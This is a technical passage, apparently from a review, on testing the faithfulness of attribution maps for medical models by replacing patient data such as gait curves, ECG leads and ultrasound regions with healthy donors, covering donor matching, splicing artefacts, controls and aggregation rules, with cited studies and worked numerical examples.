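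It is therefore an inference that a good reference for integrated gradients is also a good donor for a replacement test. The inference is reasonable for a nearly linear model, where attributions match the drops in the model's prediction, so a value that hides the disease in one also hides it in the other. It is weaker for other models, because integrated gradients changes all the variables together along a line, while the test changes one variable and leaves the rest of the patient's data alone.

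Geiger and colleagues ran replacement tests as a secondary check. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions, or growing squares around the map's centre, and filled the gaps with the image's average, the midpoint of its range or the average of all healthy training images at that location. The results varied with the filling, and they saw no clear way to tell which filling to trust. They also made a map with no attribution outside the expert outline and expected that replacing its pixels would quickly lower the classifier's confidence, but it often didn't. They wanted to measure whether a map is medically meaningful, and concluded that such tests don't do this. The result is less damaging for a test of faithfulness, because the classifier may have used information outside the outline.

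A generated donor can also make the test circular. The VAE method searches for changes that make the classifier predict "healthy", so the resulting curves are likely to produce large drops in the prediction wherever the classifier is sensitive, whether or not a healthy person's curves would look like that. The diffusion method does not use the classifier, so it is safer for a replacement test.

### Swapping whole curves with a real person's

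Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, took their replacements from real recordings. Their method, CoMTE, explains a classification by finding a small number of whole curves that would change it if they were replaced with curves from a recording in another class. They developed it mainly for supercomputers, where the classifier looks for faults instead of diseases and one recording can contain more than 800 curves of memory use, network traffic and similar measurements.

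CoMTE starts with the training examples that most resemble the recording and that the model correctly assigns to the target class, such as "healthy". For each of these donors, the basic version tries replacing each curve separately and keeps the replacement that most raises the probability of the target class. It repeats this with the remaining curves until the probability reaches 0.95. It then returns the best solution across the donors, with a penalty for replacing more than three curves. If there are only two classes, the first round is the same as the replacement test, because any rise in the probability of "healthy" is an equal fall in the probability of "pathological".

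The later rounds can find combinations that the replacement test would miss. CoMTE had to replace two curves to explain a memory leak. In another case, a model did not detect a network fault until six curves were changed together. These curves normally rise and fall in parallel, and changing only some of them did not change the model's decision.

Ates and colleagues prefer real donors because synthetic curves may break physical limits, such as how fast a counter can rise. They use one donor at a time because this guarantees a solution. If CoMTE replaces every curve, the result is the donor's own recording, which the model already assigns to the target class. A mixture of the original and donor recordings may still be unrealistic.

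They also tested CoMTE on simple models that used only five to nine curves. Its explanations included only curves that the model used. This isn't very impressive, because replacing a curve that the model doesn't use can't change its output.

The nearest healthy donor can be a poor choice for the replacement test. CoMTE measures distance over all the curves, including the diseased ones, so the healthy person nearest to a patient with a stiff knee may also have a rather stiff knee. Replacing the knee curve would then lower the model's prediction only slightly. It would be better to match on characteristics such as age and body size, or to leave the curve being replaced out of the distance.

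### Matching donors to patients

The recordings must be aligned in time before any other matching makes sense. Using ECGs from people who were sitting or running, Getnet and colleagues compared two stretches of running with the same resting ECG. The attributions differed because the heartbeats started at different points. The researchers fixed this by sliding the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat to the position where it best matched the other recording. In a replacement test, the donor's lead would also have to stay synchronized with the patient's other leads.

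Sliding does not correct for different heart rates. A donor's ECG at 60 beats per minute will soon drift out of step with a patient's at 90. Gait laboratories usually stretch or compress each stride to a standard length instead. *GenGait* (Motta, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2026), for example, converts every gait cycle to 100 time points. This lines up the cycles but removes information about how long they took.

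The donors' ages also matter. Motta and colleagues' 150 healthy training volunteers averaged 31 years old, and they say that older people need their own norms. If these volunteers were the donors for a 75-year-old patient, the test would mix the effects of disease with those of age. A similar problem could arise in Gryshchuk and colleagues' dementia study. The healthy people in their training cohorts averaged about 73, while the patients with one form of frontotemporal dementia averaged 62. If all those healthy people contributed to the mean scan, the scan would represent a brain about eleven years older than that of a typical patient with this form. Brains shrink with age, so some of the patient's tissue loss would look normal.

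It is harder to decide how fast the donor should walk, because the disease itself makes many patients walk slowly. Healthy people bend their knees less when they walk slowly. The drop in the model's prediction therefore includes the effect of the patient's slowness if the donor walks at a comfortable speed, but excludes most of it if the donor walks slowly. Motta and colleagues recorded their volunteers at slow, normal and fast speeds, and a laboratory with similar data could run the test with both kinds of donor.

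Choosing a healthy donor recorded on the same device as the patient can hide a fault in the model. In the earlier example, one hospital's cameras add jitter to its patients' ankle curves. A healthy donor from the same laboratory would have the same jitter, so replacing the ankle curve would not remove it. Using a donor from the other laboratory would remove it, and the score would fall. Comparing the two drops would show how much the model relies on the cameras' jitter.

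A generated version of the patient's own walk could in principle match on all these points. GenGait, a network trained only on healthy walkers, produces such a version, which Motta and colleagues call a normative twin. It hides one joint at a time and measures how much its estimate of that joint's movement changes. It then hides the joints that look inconsistent and reconstructs them from the rest of the body. Motta and colleagues designed GenGait for rehabilitation, not for testing attribution maps.

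Ten healthy people each imitated seven abnormal gaits to test the network. Its reconstruction brought the pelvis closer to the healthy average in 96 percent of the 70 cases, but the knee in only 61 percent. For one person who imitated the high steps of someone with a dropped foot, the knee's deviation grew from 5.4 to 10.7 degrees. If a replacement test used that knee curve, a low correlation could result from the poor reconstruction rather than from a flaw in the attribution map. The network hasn't yet been shown to work for real patients.

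### Averaging the donors or averaging the drops

One way to reduce the influence of a single donor is to use many. With *N* donors *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, there are two ways to do this:

average of the drops = *s*(*x*) − average of *s*(*x* with *v* from *h*ᵢ)

drop for the average donor = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *v* from the average of all *h*ᵢ)

The average drop across donors equals the drop with the average donor if the score depends linearly on the variable, but in general they differ. Suppose a model adds 0.02 times the squared difference between the knee angle and 60 degrees to the logit of disease. This adds 8 for a patient whose knee bends to 40 degrees, and 2 for each of two healthy donors whose knees bend to 50 and 70 degrees. Replacing the patient's knee angle with either donor's lowers the logit by 6, so the average drop is 6. The donors' average angle is 60 degrees, which adds nothing to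 the logit, so using it gives a drop of 8. If replacing the hip data lowers the logit by 7 under both procedures, the knee ranks above the hip with the average donor but below it with the average drop.

A model that is linear on the logit scale can show the same effect if the score is a probability. Suppose a patient has a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.982, and two donors lower the logit to 3 and −1. The probabilities after replacement are 0.953 and 0.269, so the average drop is 0.371. Replacing the patient's data with the average of the two donors' values lowers the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.731, a drop of 0.251.

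Averaging the drops over donors is usually better than using a single average curve, because every donor is a real person and the result includes the normal variation between healthy people. It also shows how much the drops vary from donor to donor. The computation is modest when there are few variables. For example, six curves and 50 donors take 301 runs of the model, including one for the original recording. The map should then be an average over the same donors, like the maps from 50 healthy cases in Geiger and colleagues' comparison. Some evaluators deliberately avoid using the same reference for the map and the test. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the average training colour to avoid matching the black reference used for its integrated gradients maps.

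### How much the choice can change a ranking

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues made an early measurement of this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023). They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps, one of them random, with six measures of faithfulness, including the single-feature test and the version that replaces sets of features. They repeated the scoring with black, white and two kinds of random pixels as replacements.

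Stassin and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite order, with an adjustment for ties. A value of 0.9 means that the rankings agree on 95 percent of pairs, and 0.2 means that they agree on 60 percent. For five of the six measures, all the coefficients between replacements were below 0.9, and for some measures they fell below 0.2. For the sixth, Selectivity, which removes square patches in order of importance, they stayed above 0.85. This is mildly encouraging because patches are closer to whole gait curves than single pixels are, but Stassin and colleagues did not test whether the patches were the reason. They recommend using several replacements.

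In a newer study, Picard and colleagues found the same instability with more than 15 attribution methods and a wider range of replacements, including local averages and shuffled pixels. They measured how quickly the model's output fell as they removed the most important pixels, and the ranking of methods depended heavily on the replacement. The opposite procedure, which adds important pixels to an empty image, gave steadier rankings. However, 80 percent of its score came from images unlike the training data, so its stability gives little reason to trust it.

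They also proved that the best attribution map depends on the replacement for linear models. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input gives the best possible order. If random noise between 0 and 1 is added to the feature instead, the expected change depends only on the weight, and the gradient alone is best. With a healthy donor, the change would be the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the donor's, so the order of the features can differ between donors.

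*Learn to Rank* (2026) accounts for this by averaging its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, though an average can hide disagreement between them. None of these studies on photographs compared healthy donors, so it is unclear how much rankings would change if, say, one volunteer were swapped for another of the same age. A laboratory can check this for its own model by repeating the test with each donor and reporting the range of correlations as well as the average.

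## Does a drop show that the model used the variable, or that the altered input looked strange?

A well-matched donor makes the replacement curve realistic, but the whole recording can still be unrealistic. After a stroke, many people can't bend one knee enough to clear the floor, so they raise the pelvis on that side while the leg swings forward. If a healthy knee curve replaces the patient's own but the raised pelvis stays, the foot swings unrealistically high. The model's score may drop because the knee is now healthy or because the curves don't fit together, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

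### Realistic curves in unrealistic combinations

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) studies importance measures that shuffle one variable across a dataset. Shuffling can produce what the paper calls "impossible data", such as retired children or people who finished high school before they were born. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model must extrapolate. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that a model's general decline on such off-distribution inputs can fully account for a map's apparent faithfulness.

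The problem gets worse as the variables become more correlated. In one of Borgonovo and colleagues' examples, two variables have a correlation of 0.95. If both are normally distributed, one person's two values typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. Replacing one of them with another random person's value raises the typical difference to about 1.4.

A mismatch can hide a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the logit of disease for each degree of knee bend a person lacks. In the training data, people raise the pelvis by half a degree for each missing degree of knee bend, and the model also adds 0.02 times the square of any departure from this pattern, in degrees. For a patient who lacks 20 degrees of knee bend and raises the pelvis by 10, the model adds 2 for the knee and nothing for the mismatch. Replacing the patient's knee curve with a healthy one removes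 the 2, but the raised pelvis now departs from the pattern by 10 degrees, which adds 2 back. The logit does not drop, even though the model relies on the knee.

If the model subtracted the mismatch term instead of adding it, the drop would be 4, twice the knee's contribution. The mismatch is zero for everyone in the training data, so the data can't determine which of the two models a laboratory gets.

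Borgonovo and colleagues propose replacements that preserve the links between variables. One of their methods predicts a variable from all the others, keeps the predicted part and exchanges only the remainder with another case. They first convert the values to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. But this doesn't work well for a healthy replacement, because a knee curve that fits the rest of a stroke patient's gait is usually not healthy. The patient's raised pelvis predicts a stiff knee, so the new knee curve would be stiff too, and the drop would be close to zero. As they point out, the method measures only the information that a variable adds to the others.

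Replacing the knee and pelvis together would avoid the mismatch in the example and give the correct drop of 2, but it would give one drop for both variables instead of one for each. A network that generates a consistent healthy gait would do the same for the whole body, though Sarpong and Commey note that such a network needs its own validation.

### Controls for the effect of splicing

A laboratory can estimate how much of a drop comes from the splicing by making further replacements that don't remove any disease.

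In a patient-to-patient swap, the donor has the same disorder at a similar severity. The disease stays in the recording, so the score should hardly change. Any drop comes from the splice or from differences between the two patients. Subtracting this drop from the one for a healthy donor gives a better estimate of how much removing the disease lowers the score. The numbers below are invented drops in the logit.

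| Variable | Attribution | Drop, healthy donor | Drop, patient donor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Hip | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Ankle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Almost any new hip curve lowers the score in this example, whether or not it is healthy. Pearson's coefficient between the attributions and the uncorrected drops is 0.54, which would make the map look mediocre. The coefficient is 1.00 when the differences replace the drops. But the correction is incomplete, because another patient's stiff knee fits a raised pelvis better than a healthy knee does. Swapping in another patient's data can therefore underestimate the mismatch that a healthy donor creates.

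A healthy-to-healthy swap replaces one curve in a healthy person's recording with the same curve from another healthy person. If the logit of disease rises, the splice itself pushes the prediction toward disease, and the drops for patients are probably too small. The logit is a better score here than the probability of disease, which is near zero for a healthy person and barely changes.

One can also put the patient's curve into the healthy recording. In the model that adds the mismatch term, the stiff knee raises the healthy person's logit by 4, while the healthy knee leaves the patient's unchanged. In the model that subtracts the term, the stiff knee leaves the healthy person's logit unchanged, while the healthy knee lowers the patient's by 4. The average size of the two changes is 2 in both models, which is the knee's true contribution. A large gap between the two changes shows that the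 knee's effect depends on the other curves, but this could be due to either the mismatch or a combination that the model learned from real patients.

A control replacement changes a region of equal size elsewhere in the input. This control matters most for images, where replacing a larger region tends to change the output more, whatever the region contains. It is harder to arrange when the input is six gait curves, because the five curves not being tested may also show the disease.

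Finally, repeated draws with different donors show how much the result depends on chance.

### An echocardiography study with a control region

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, combined an equal-sized control with repeated draws. They used two networks that estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from 32-frame ultrasound videos. For R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, they made attribution maps with Grad-CAM. For VideoMAE, a transformer, which relates patches of the video to each other, they used a method that traces relevance through those relations. Experts had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each video.

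Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7 by 7 grid. They filled the cells covering the ventricle with random pixels from elsewhere in the same image, inside the ultrasound's field of view but outside the ventricle. They call this filling a composition-matched surrogate, because it keeps the local mix of brightness but destroys the structure. They avoided black, which the network might treat as a signal. The filling doesn't come from a healthy person, so the study measures the effect of removing the ventricle's structure, not of making the ventricle healthy.

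For the control, they filled the same number of cells elsewhere in the same way. They then computed

*u* = |EF(ventricle replaced) − EF(original)| − |EF(control replaced) − EF(original)|

where EF is the predicted ejection fraction. If the prediction changes from 60 to 48 percent without the ventricle and from 60 to 58 with the control region replaced, *u* is 12 − 2 = 10, and the ratio of the two changes is 6. The formula ignores the direction of each change, which a test with healthy replacements would need to keep.

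In adults, replacing the ventricle changed R(2+1)D's predictions 6.0 times as much as replacing the control region did. The ratio was only 2.0 for VideoMAE in adults, and 3.4 for R(2+1)D on children's videos. The maps barely reflected this difference between the networks. Their overlap with the experts' outlines was 4.20 times the chance level for R(2+1)D, only 18 percent higher than the 3.55 times for VideoMAE. For VideoMAE, high overlap also did not identify the cases in which the network depended on the ventricle (AUROC 0.515).

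Han and Kim also replaced the highlighted region, leaving out any cells inside the ventricle, because a map might correctly highlight something outside the ventricle that the network uses. The network used this region but not the ventricle in only 3.3 percent of VideoMAE cases and 4.8 percent of R(2+1)D cases. Neither replacement had an appreciable effect beyond the control in 62 percent of VideoMAE cases and 13 percent of R(2+1)D cases.

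Because the filling is random, *u* varies from draw to draw. Han and Kim ran two independent batches of three draws per case and computed the reliability

λ = Cov(*A*, *B*) / Var((*A* + *B*)/2)

where *A* and *B* are a case's average *u* in the two batches. The numerator is the variation between cases that both batches share, and the denominator is the total variation of the pooled result. If the batches have equal spread and a correlation of 0.82, λ is 0.90. The measured values ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so little of the difference between cases came from the random draws.

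High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that recurs in every draw, since a network that always reacts strongly to scrambled pixels in the middle of the heart would also produce a high λ. The control removes this reaction only if scrambled pixels elsewhere cause an equally strong one. They may not, because blood looks darker than tissue on ultrasound, so filling the ventricle with pixels from its surroundings probably changes its brightness more than the control region's. This would weaken Han and Kim's interpretation that they measured dependence on the ventricle's structure rather than its brightness. They also acknowledge that a network could get the same information from the surrounding heart muscle and so appear not to use the ventricle.

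Replacing the ventricle only in the two frames that had expert outlines reversed the result. The average change in prediction was 0.0173 for the ventricle and 0.0182 for the control region, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 95 percent of cases, neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region had an appreciable effect. These small changes don't show that VideoMAE ignores the ventricle, because the other 30 frames still contained it. Replacing only a few time points of a knee curve could likewise make the knee look irrelevant, so replacing the whole curve is safer.

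### A map restricted to the diseased region

Geiger and colleagues had no such control in their replacement tests, so they couldn't tell why even the map restricted to the experts' outline did worse than they expected on all three datasets. The classifier may have used information outside the outline, which would make the restricted map unfaithful. Or the altered images may have looked so unusual that this determined how fast the classifier's confidence fell, whichever pixels the map selected.

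Swapping tissue between patients might help show whether a drop occurs because the model used the variable or because the altered input looked strange. One could replace the tissue outside the outline first with healthy tissue and then with tissue from another patient who has the same disease. If only the healthy tissue lowers the score, the classifier probably uses signs of disease outside the outline. If both lower it equally, the disruption of the image is the more likely cause.

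### Replacement values that resemble one class

An altered input can also resemble one of the classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues studied this with two types of network on four public datasets, including engine noise and measurements from semiconductor manufacturing. They replaced the time points with the highest attributions first, then repeated the test starting with the lowest. Their degradation score is the average difference in the predicted class's probability between the two runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a useful map should score well above 0.

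They also computed a stricter score, which subtracts half the difference between the averages of the two classes:

adjusted score = overall average − ½ |average for class 1 − average for class 0|

When each class has the same number of cases, as in their samples, this is the average for the class with the lower score. The other class's average can be calculated from this and the overall average. The results below are for occlusion maps.

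| Dataset and network | Replacement | Overall | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zeros | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Random noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Local average | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |

The same method therefore looked good for one class and nearly useless for the other. The adjustment made less difference on the fourth dataset, ElectricDevices, where the score with ResNet and zeros fell only from 0.271 to 0.226. But this dataset has seven classes, and averaging the differences over all pairs of classes can hide a large gap between two of them.

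Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with one class. If zeros resemble class 0, replacing parts of a class 0 recording with zeros reinforces the prediction even when those parts were important. The choice of replacement value can also change the result. On FordB, the adjusted score for InceptionTime's occlusion maps was 0.039 with a replacement value of 0.5 and −0.076 with −1.

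Using healthy donors makes the test asymmetric by design. Healthy curves should lower a patient's disease score, but they can't remove the evidence of health from a healthy person's recording. Testing maps for healthy people would need donors with the disease, and a study should report results for patients and healthy people separately.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, a follow-up that used synthetic curves, compared the degradation score with how well the maps located the patterns planted in them. The maps located the patterns better for class 1 on seven of eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 on six of eight. Spearman's coefficient between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. The replacement test could still be right, because a network can recognise a long pattern from its edges alone, and a faithful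 map would then miss most of the planted pattern.

### Adversarial values instead of healthy ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose taking replacement values from an adversarial counterpart of the input instead of from another case. The counterpart is a copy of the input with limited changes chosen to make the model fail. They create it by repeatedly adjusting all the values in the direction that most increases the model's error. They choose the size of the changes so that accuracy falls to about chance when every value comes from the counterpart. They then replace only the original values that the map ranks highest or lowest. The replacements stay fairly close to the original values, so they don't create black patches or silent gaps.

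They checked for bias using random maps, for which replacing the "most important" values first should lower accuracy as much as replacing the "least important" first. The normalised gap between the two accuracy curves should therefore be zero. For time windows in recordings of brain activity, the gap was 0.126 with zeros, 0.006 with values interpolated from the rest of the signal and 0.003 with adversarial values. For audio spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, the gaps were 0.002, 0.088 and 0.001 respectively. Adversarial values also gave the most consistent rankings of attribution methods in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a consistent ranking can still be biased.

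Some maps scored very differently depending on the replacement values. Maps of signed gradients on spectrograms ranked first with interpolation, with a gap of 0.657, but did no better than a random map with adversarial values, where the gap was 0.003.

The problem of combinations remains, however. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) had already objected to an earlier test of this kind in *EvalAttAI*, because an adversarial change is designed for the whole image and applying it to only some pixels breaks its continuity. Adversarial values also have no medical meaning. Small changes that fool the classifier may leave a knee curve looking just as stiff as before, and the drop would then show where the classifier is vulnerable rather than what it would predict if the knee were healthy.

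### Is a reaction to a strange input still evidence?

One could reply that the model did produce the lower score. If faithfulness is about the model and not the patient, the model's response to an impossible gait is as much a fact about the model as any other response.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend this view for some purposes. They compare interventional Shapley values, which fill in missing variables without regard to the others, as a splice does, with observational ones, which use values that usually accompany the other variables. Using data from a health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years without body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with variables in the model, such as waist circumference, while the interventional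 version gave it none. Requiring realistic combinations can therefore assign importance to a variable that the model never uses.

They also tested both versions on a model that predicts loan defaults. Setting an applicant's features to the average lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster in the order of their interventional values than in the order of their observational values. This result is nearly guaranteed because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average. But the replacements do resemble changes an applicant might make, such as paying off one debt without changing anything else. A stroke patient whose knee recovers will probably stop raising the pelvis as well, so the spliced recording is unlikely to match how the patient will move after recovering.

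Chen and colleagues prefer the observational version when the aim is to learn about the world. In simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the 40 than the interventional version did.

The reply leaves open whether the drop reflects how the model handles real patients. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows that classifiers that differ only where data are sparse can have drastically different interventional Shapley values. Similarly, the two gait models at the start of this section agree on the score of every real person in the example, but the drop for the knee is 0 in one and 4 in the other. Both drops are facts about the models, but the difference between the models would never affect a diagnosis.

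*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with this by defining a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effects of valid interventions. Masking text is valid if the model saw masked text during training. A gait laboratory could follow this rule by including spliced recordings in the training data from the start. It would then have to decide whether to label a stroke patient's recording with healthy knee data spliced in as "pathological" or "healthy", and that decision would affect the size of the drop.

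## How do summing, averaging and taking maxima change the result?

Replacing a patient's knee curve gives one drop in the prediction, but the attribution map has a value for each of the curve's 101 time points. Computing a correlation therefore requires combining those values into one number, a step called aggregation or pooling. Depending on the rule used to combine them, the same map can look perfect or poor.

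| Rule | How to compute it | What it assumes about importance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the values with their signs | Opposing contributions cancel |
| Mean | Divide the sum by the number of values | The typical contribution per value matters |
| Sum of absolute values | Remove the signs, then add | Opposing contributions both count |
| L2 norm | Square the values, add them, take the square root | Both count, and large values count most |
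| Maximum | Keep the highest value | Only the strongest point matters |
| High percentile | Keep the value that, say, 99 percent of the values don't exceed | Strong points matter, but the few most extreme may be errors |

The 99th percentile is the second-highest value in a curve of 101 points, whereas about 100 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) lie above it in a brain region of 10,000 voxels.

The worked example had four variables with three time points each. Replacing each variable with healthy data lowered the logit by 3 for the knee, 1 for the hip, 2 for the ankle and 0 for the pelvis. The table below applies five of the aggregation rules to the example's attribution map. Three time points are too few for a percentile to differ much from the maximum.

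| Rule | Knee | Hip | Ankle | Pelvis | Pearson's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| L2 norm | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

The map is exactly right in every row. The correlation falls mostly because of the hip, whose three contributions are 2, 0 and −1. Replacing the whole hip curve removes both the 2 and the −1, so the logit falls by only 1. The sum of absolute values is 3, which ties the hip with the knee, while the maximum keeps only the 2 and ranks the hip first. Spearman's coefficient falls in the same order, to 0.63 for the sum of absolute values, 0.40 for the L2 norm and 0.32 for the maximum. When the drop is measured in probability instead of the logit, Pearson's coefficient falls further, to 0.59 for the sum of absolute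 values and 0.11 for the maximum.

The sum of absolute values and the maximum, in the lower rows, would suit an experiment that replaced each time point separately. For the hip's three time points, the logit would fall by 2, stay the same and rise by 1. The sum of absolute values, 3, matches the total size of these changes, and the maximum, 2, matches the largest fall. A laboratory that replaces whole curves doesn't have this reason to use either rule.

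### Why the sum equals the drop

Suppose the score is a constant plus one term for each variable:

*s*(*x*) = *c* + *g*ₖₙₑₑ(*x*) + *g*ₕᵢₚ(*x*) + *g*ₐₙₖₗₑ(*x*) + *g*ₚₑₗᵥᵢₛ(*x*)

Each term can be any smooth function of its own curve alone, so the time points within a curve may interact. Replacing the patient's knee curve with the reference's changes only the knee term, so the prediction drops by *g*ₖₙₑₑ(*x*) − *g*ₖₙₑₑ(*h*), where *h* is the healthy reference.

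Integrated gradients computes the knee's attributions from the slopes of the score with respect to the knee's values, and those slopes depend only on the knee term. Completeness therefore holds for the knee term by itself, so the knee's attributions add up to *g*ₖₙₑₑ(*x*) − *g*ₖₙₑₑ(*h*), which is the drop. The knee's Shapley values, if computed for individual time points, also add up to the drop. Completeness of the whole map would not guarantee this, because it constrains only the sum of all the attributions.

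The sum also accounts for interactions between values within a curve, but the maximum does not. Suppose the model multiplies ten knee values, all of which are 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference. Integrated gradients gives each value a contribution of 0.1. These add up to 1, which is how much the score falls when the knee curve is replaced. The maximum is only 0.1, so a hip curve with a single contribution of 0.5 would look five times as important as the knee, although replacing it lowers the score by only half as much.

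Interactions between variables can cause a mismatch between attributions and prediction drops that no aggregation rule can fix. Suppose a model multiplies a knee value by a hip value and adds 0.8 times an ankle value, where each value is 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference. As with the earlier product of two variables, integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit for the product equally, but replacing either variable removes the whole product. The attributions are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, while the drops are 1, 1 and 0.8, which gives a Pearson coefficient of −1.00. Each variable has only one value, so summing, averaging and taking the maximum all give the same result.

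### Where the sum misleads

Grad-CAM's values don't add up to a difference in score, so their sum need not match a drop in score. The values also tend to be spread out. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks on about 45,000 brain scans to predict measurements of single structures, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. The Grad-CAM maps were often diffuse or lay beside the structure.

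Summing a diffuse map favours large areas. Suppose a small structure covers 4 cells of a map, each with a value of 0.9, and the surrounding tissue covers 40 cells, each with a value of 0.1. The sums are 3.6 and 4.0, so the surrounding tissue ranks first. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.1, so the structure ranks first, which is more sensible if the model relies on it. But if the map's highest value is in the wrong place, the maximum ranks the wrong region first.

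Grad-CAM often can't distinguish between gait curves. Many convolutional networks take the curves as parallel channels, like the red, green and blue of a colour image, and mix them in the first layer, so Grad-CAM gives one value per moment of the stride for all the curves together. Every curve then has the same sum and the same maximum, and a correlation can't be computed. The same happens when a map is zero everywhere. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found all-zero Grad-CAM maps for some images and left those images out of their analysis. A replacement test that left out such patients without reporting it would hide some of the method's clearest failures.

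Noise can distort sums even for methods that satisfy completeness in theory. Suppose each value in a map has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors partly cancel in a sum over 101 time points, leaving a typical error of about 0.5. This matters little for a knee that contributes 3 in total, but it is larger than the contribution of a variable that adds only 0.3, all at one time point. Taking the maximum would probably still reveal that contribution, since the highest of 101 such errors is only about 0.13 on average. The error in the sum grows with the length of the recording, and would typically be about 3.5 for an ECG lead with 5,000 samples (ten seconds at 500 samples per second).

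Taking absolute values before summing makes this worse because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Suppose the knee's contribution of 3 is spread evenly over its 101 points, the pelvis contributes nothing, and both have the same noise as before. The signed sums are about 3 and 0, give or take 0.5. The sums of absolute values are about 4.7 and 4.0, so the pelvis looks nearly as important as the knee.

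Some of this noise comes from approximation. Integrated gradients averages slopes over a finite number of steps, and completeness is a way to check whether there were enough. Arras and colleagues raised the number of steps from 300 to as many as 30,000, until the attributions added up to within 1 percent of the difference in score, and discarded images that never met that threshold. This check is worth copying, but it tests only the total, so it can miss errors in two variables that offset each other.

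Averaging can misrank variables of unequal length. Gait curves usually have the same number of points, but image regions differ in size. If the map is complete and the model has no interactions between regions, the sum of a region's attributions equals the drop in the score when that region is replaced. For example, if replacing a region of 400 pixels lowers the score by 4 and replacing a region of 10 pixels lowers it by 1, the sums are also 4 and 1. The means are 0.01 and 0.1, so averaging ranks the smaller region higher even though replacing it changes the score less.

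For other maps, the sum may measure little besides the region's size. For example, a map with the same positive value at every pixel contains no information about the model. Suppose four regions have 10, 20, 40 and 80 pixels, and replacing them lowers the logit by 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. The summed attributions are proportional to the sizes, so their correlation with the drops is 0.99. Any study with regions of different sizes should therefore report how well size alone correlates with the drops.

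The maximum can also work better than the sum for a reason unrelated to noise or size. Many networks use max pooling, which keeps only a filter's strongest response over a stretch of time. Such a network might respond to how abnormal a curve is at its worst moment and ignore how long the abnormality lasts. If the logit rises by the largest deviation in each curve, and a map marks every time point with its deviation from the healthy reference, then the map's maximum over a curve equals that curve's effect on the logit, while its sum also depends on how long the abnormality lasts.

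| Variable | Values in the map | Sum | Maximum | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hip | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ankle | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Pelvis | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.63 with the sum and 1.00 with the maximum. The maximum does better here because it hides an error in the map, which assigns a contribution of 2 to each of the ankle's three abnormal time points, although the model's score would be the same if only one of them were abnormal. Integrated gradients would give the ankle a total of 2, so its sums would match the drops perfectly.

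A map can have a coefficient of 1.00 even if it identifies the right joint but the wrong part of the stride. This error doesn't matter to a clinician who only wants to know which joint influenced the diagnosis, but it would mislead one who wants to know which part of the stride to look at.

### Measured effects of the rule

Several measurements of how much aggregation matters come from other kinds of evaluation. They show how large the effect can be, but can't determine which aggregation rule suits a test that replaces patient data with healthy data.

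*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers, so a map can have that many values per word. Zaman and Belinkov gave the models English sentences and their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. Reasoning that a faithful method should explain similar inputs similarly, they computed Spearman's coefficient between the attributions of matching words.

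| Attribution method | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |

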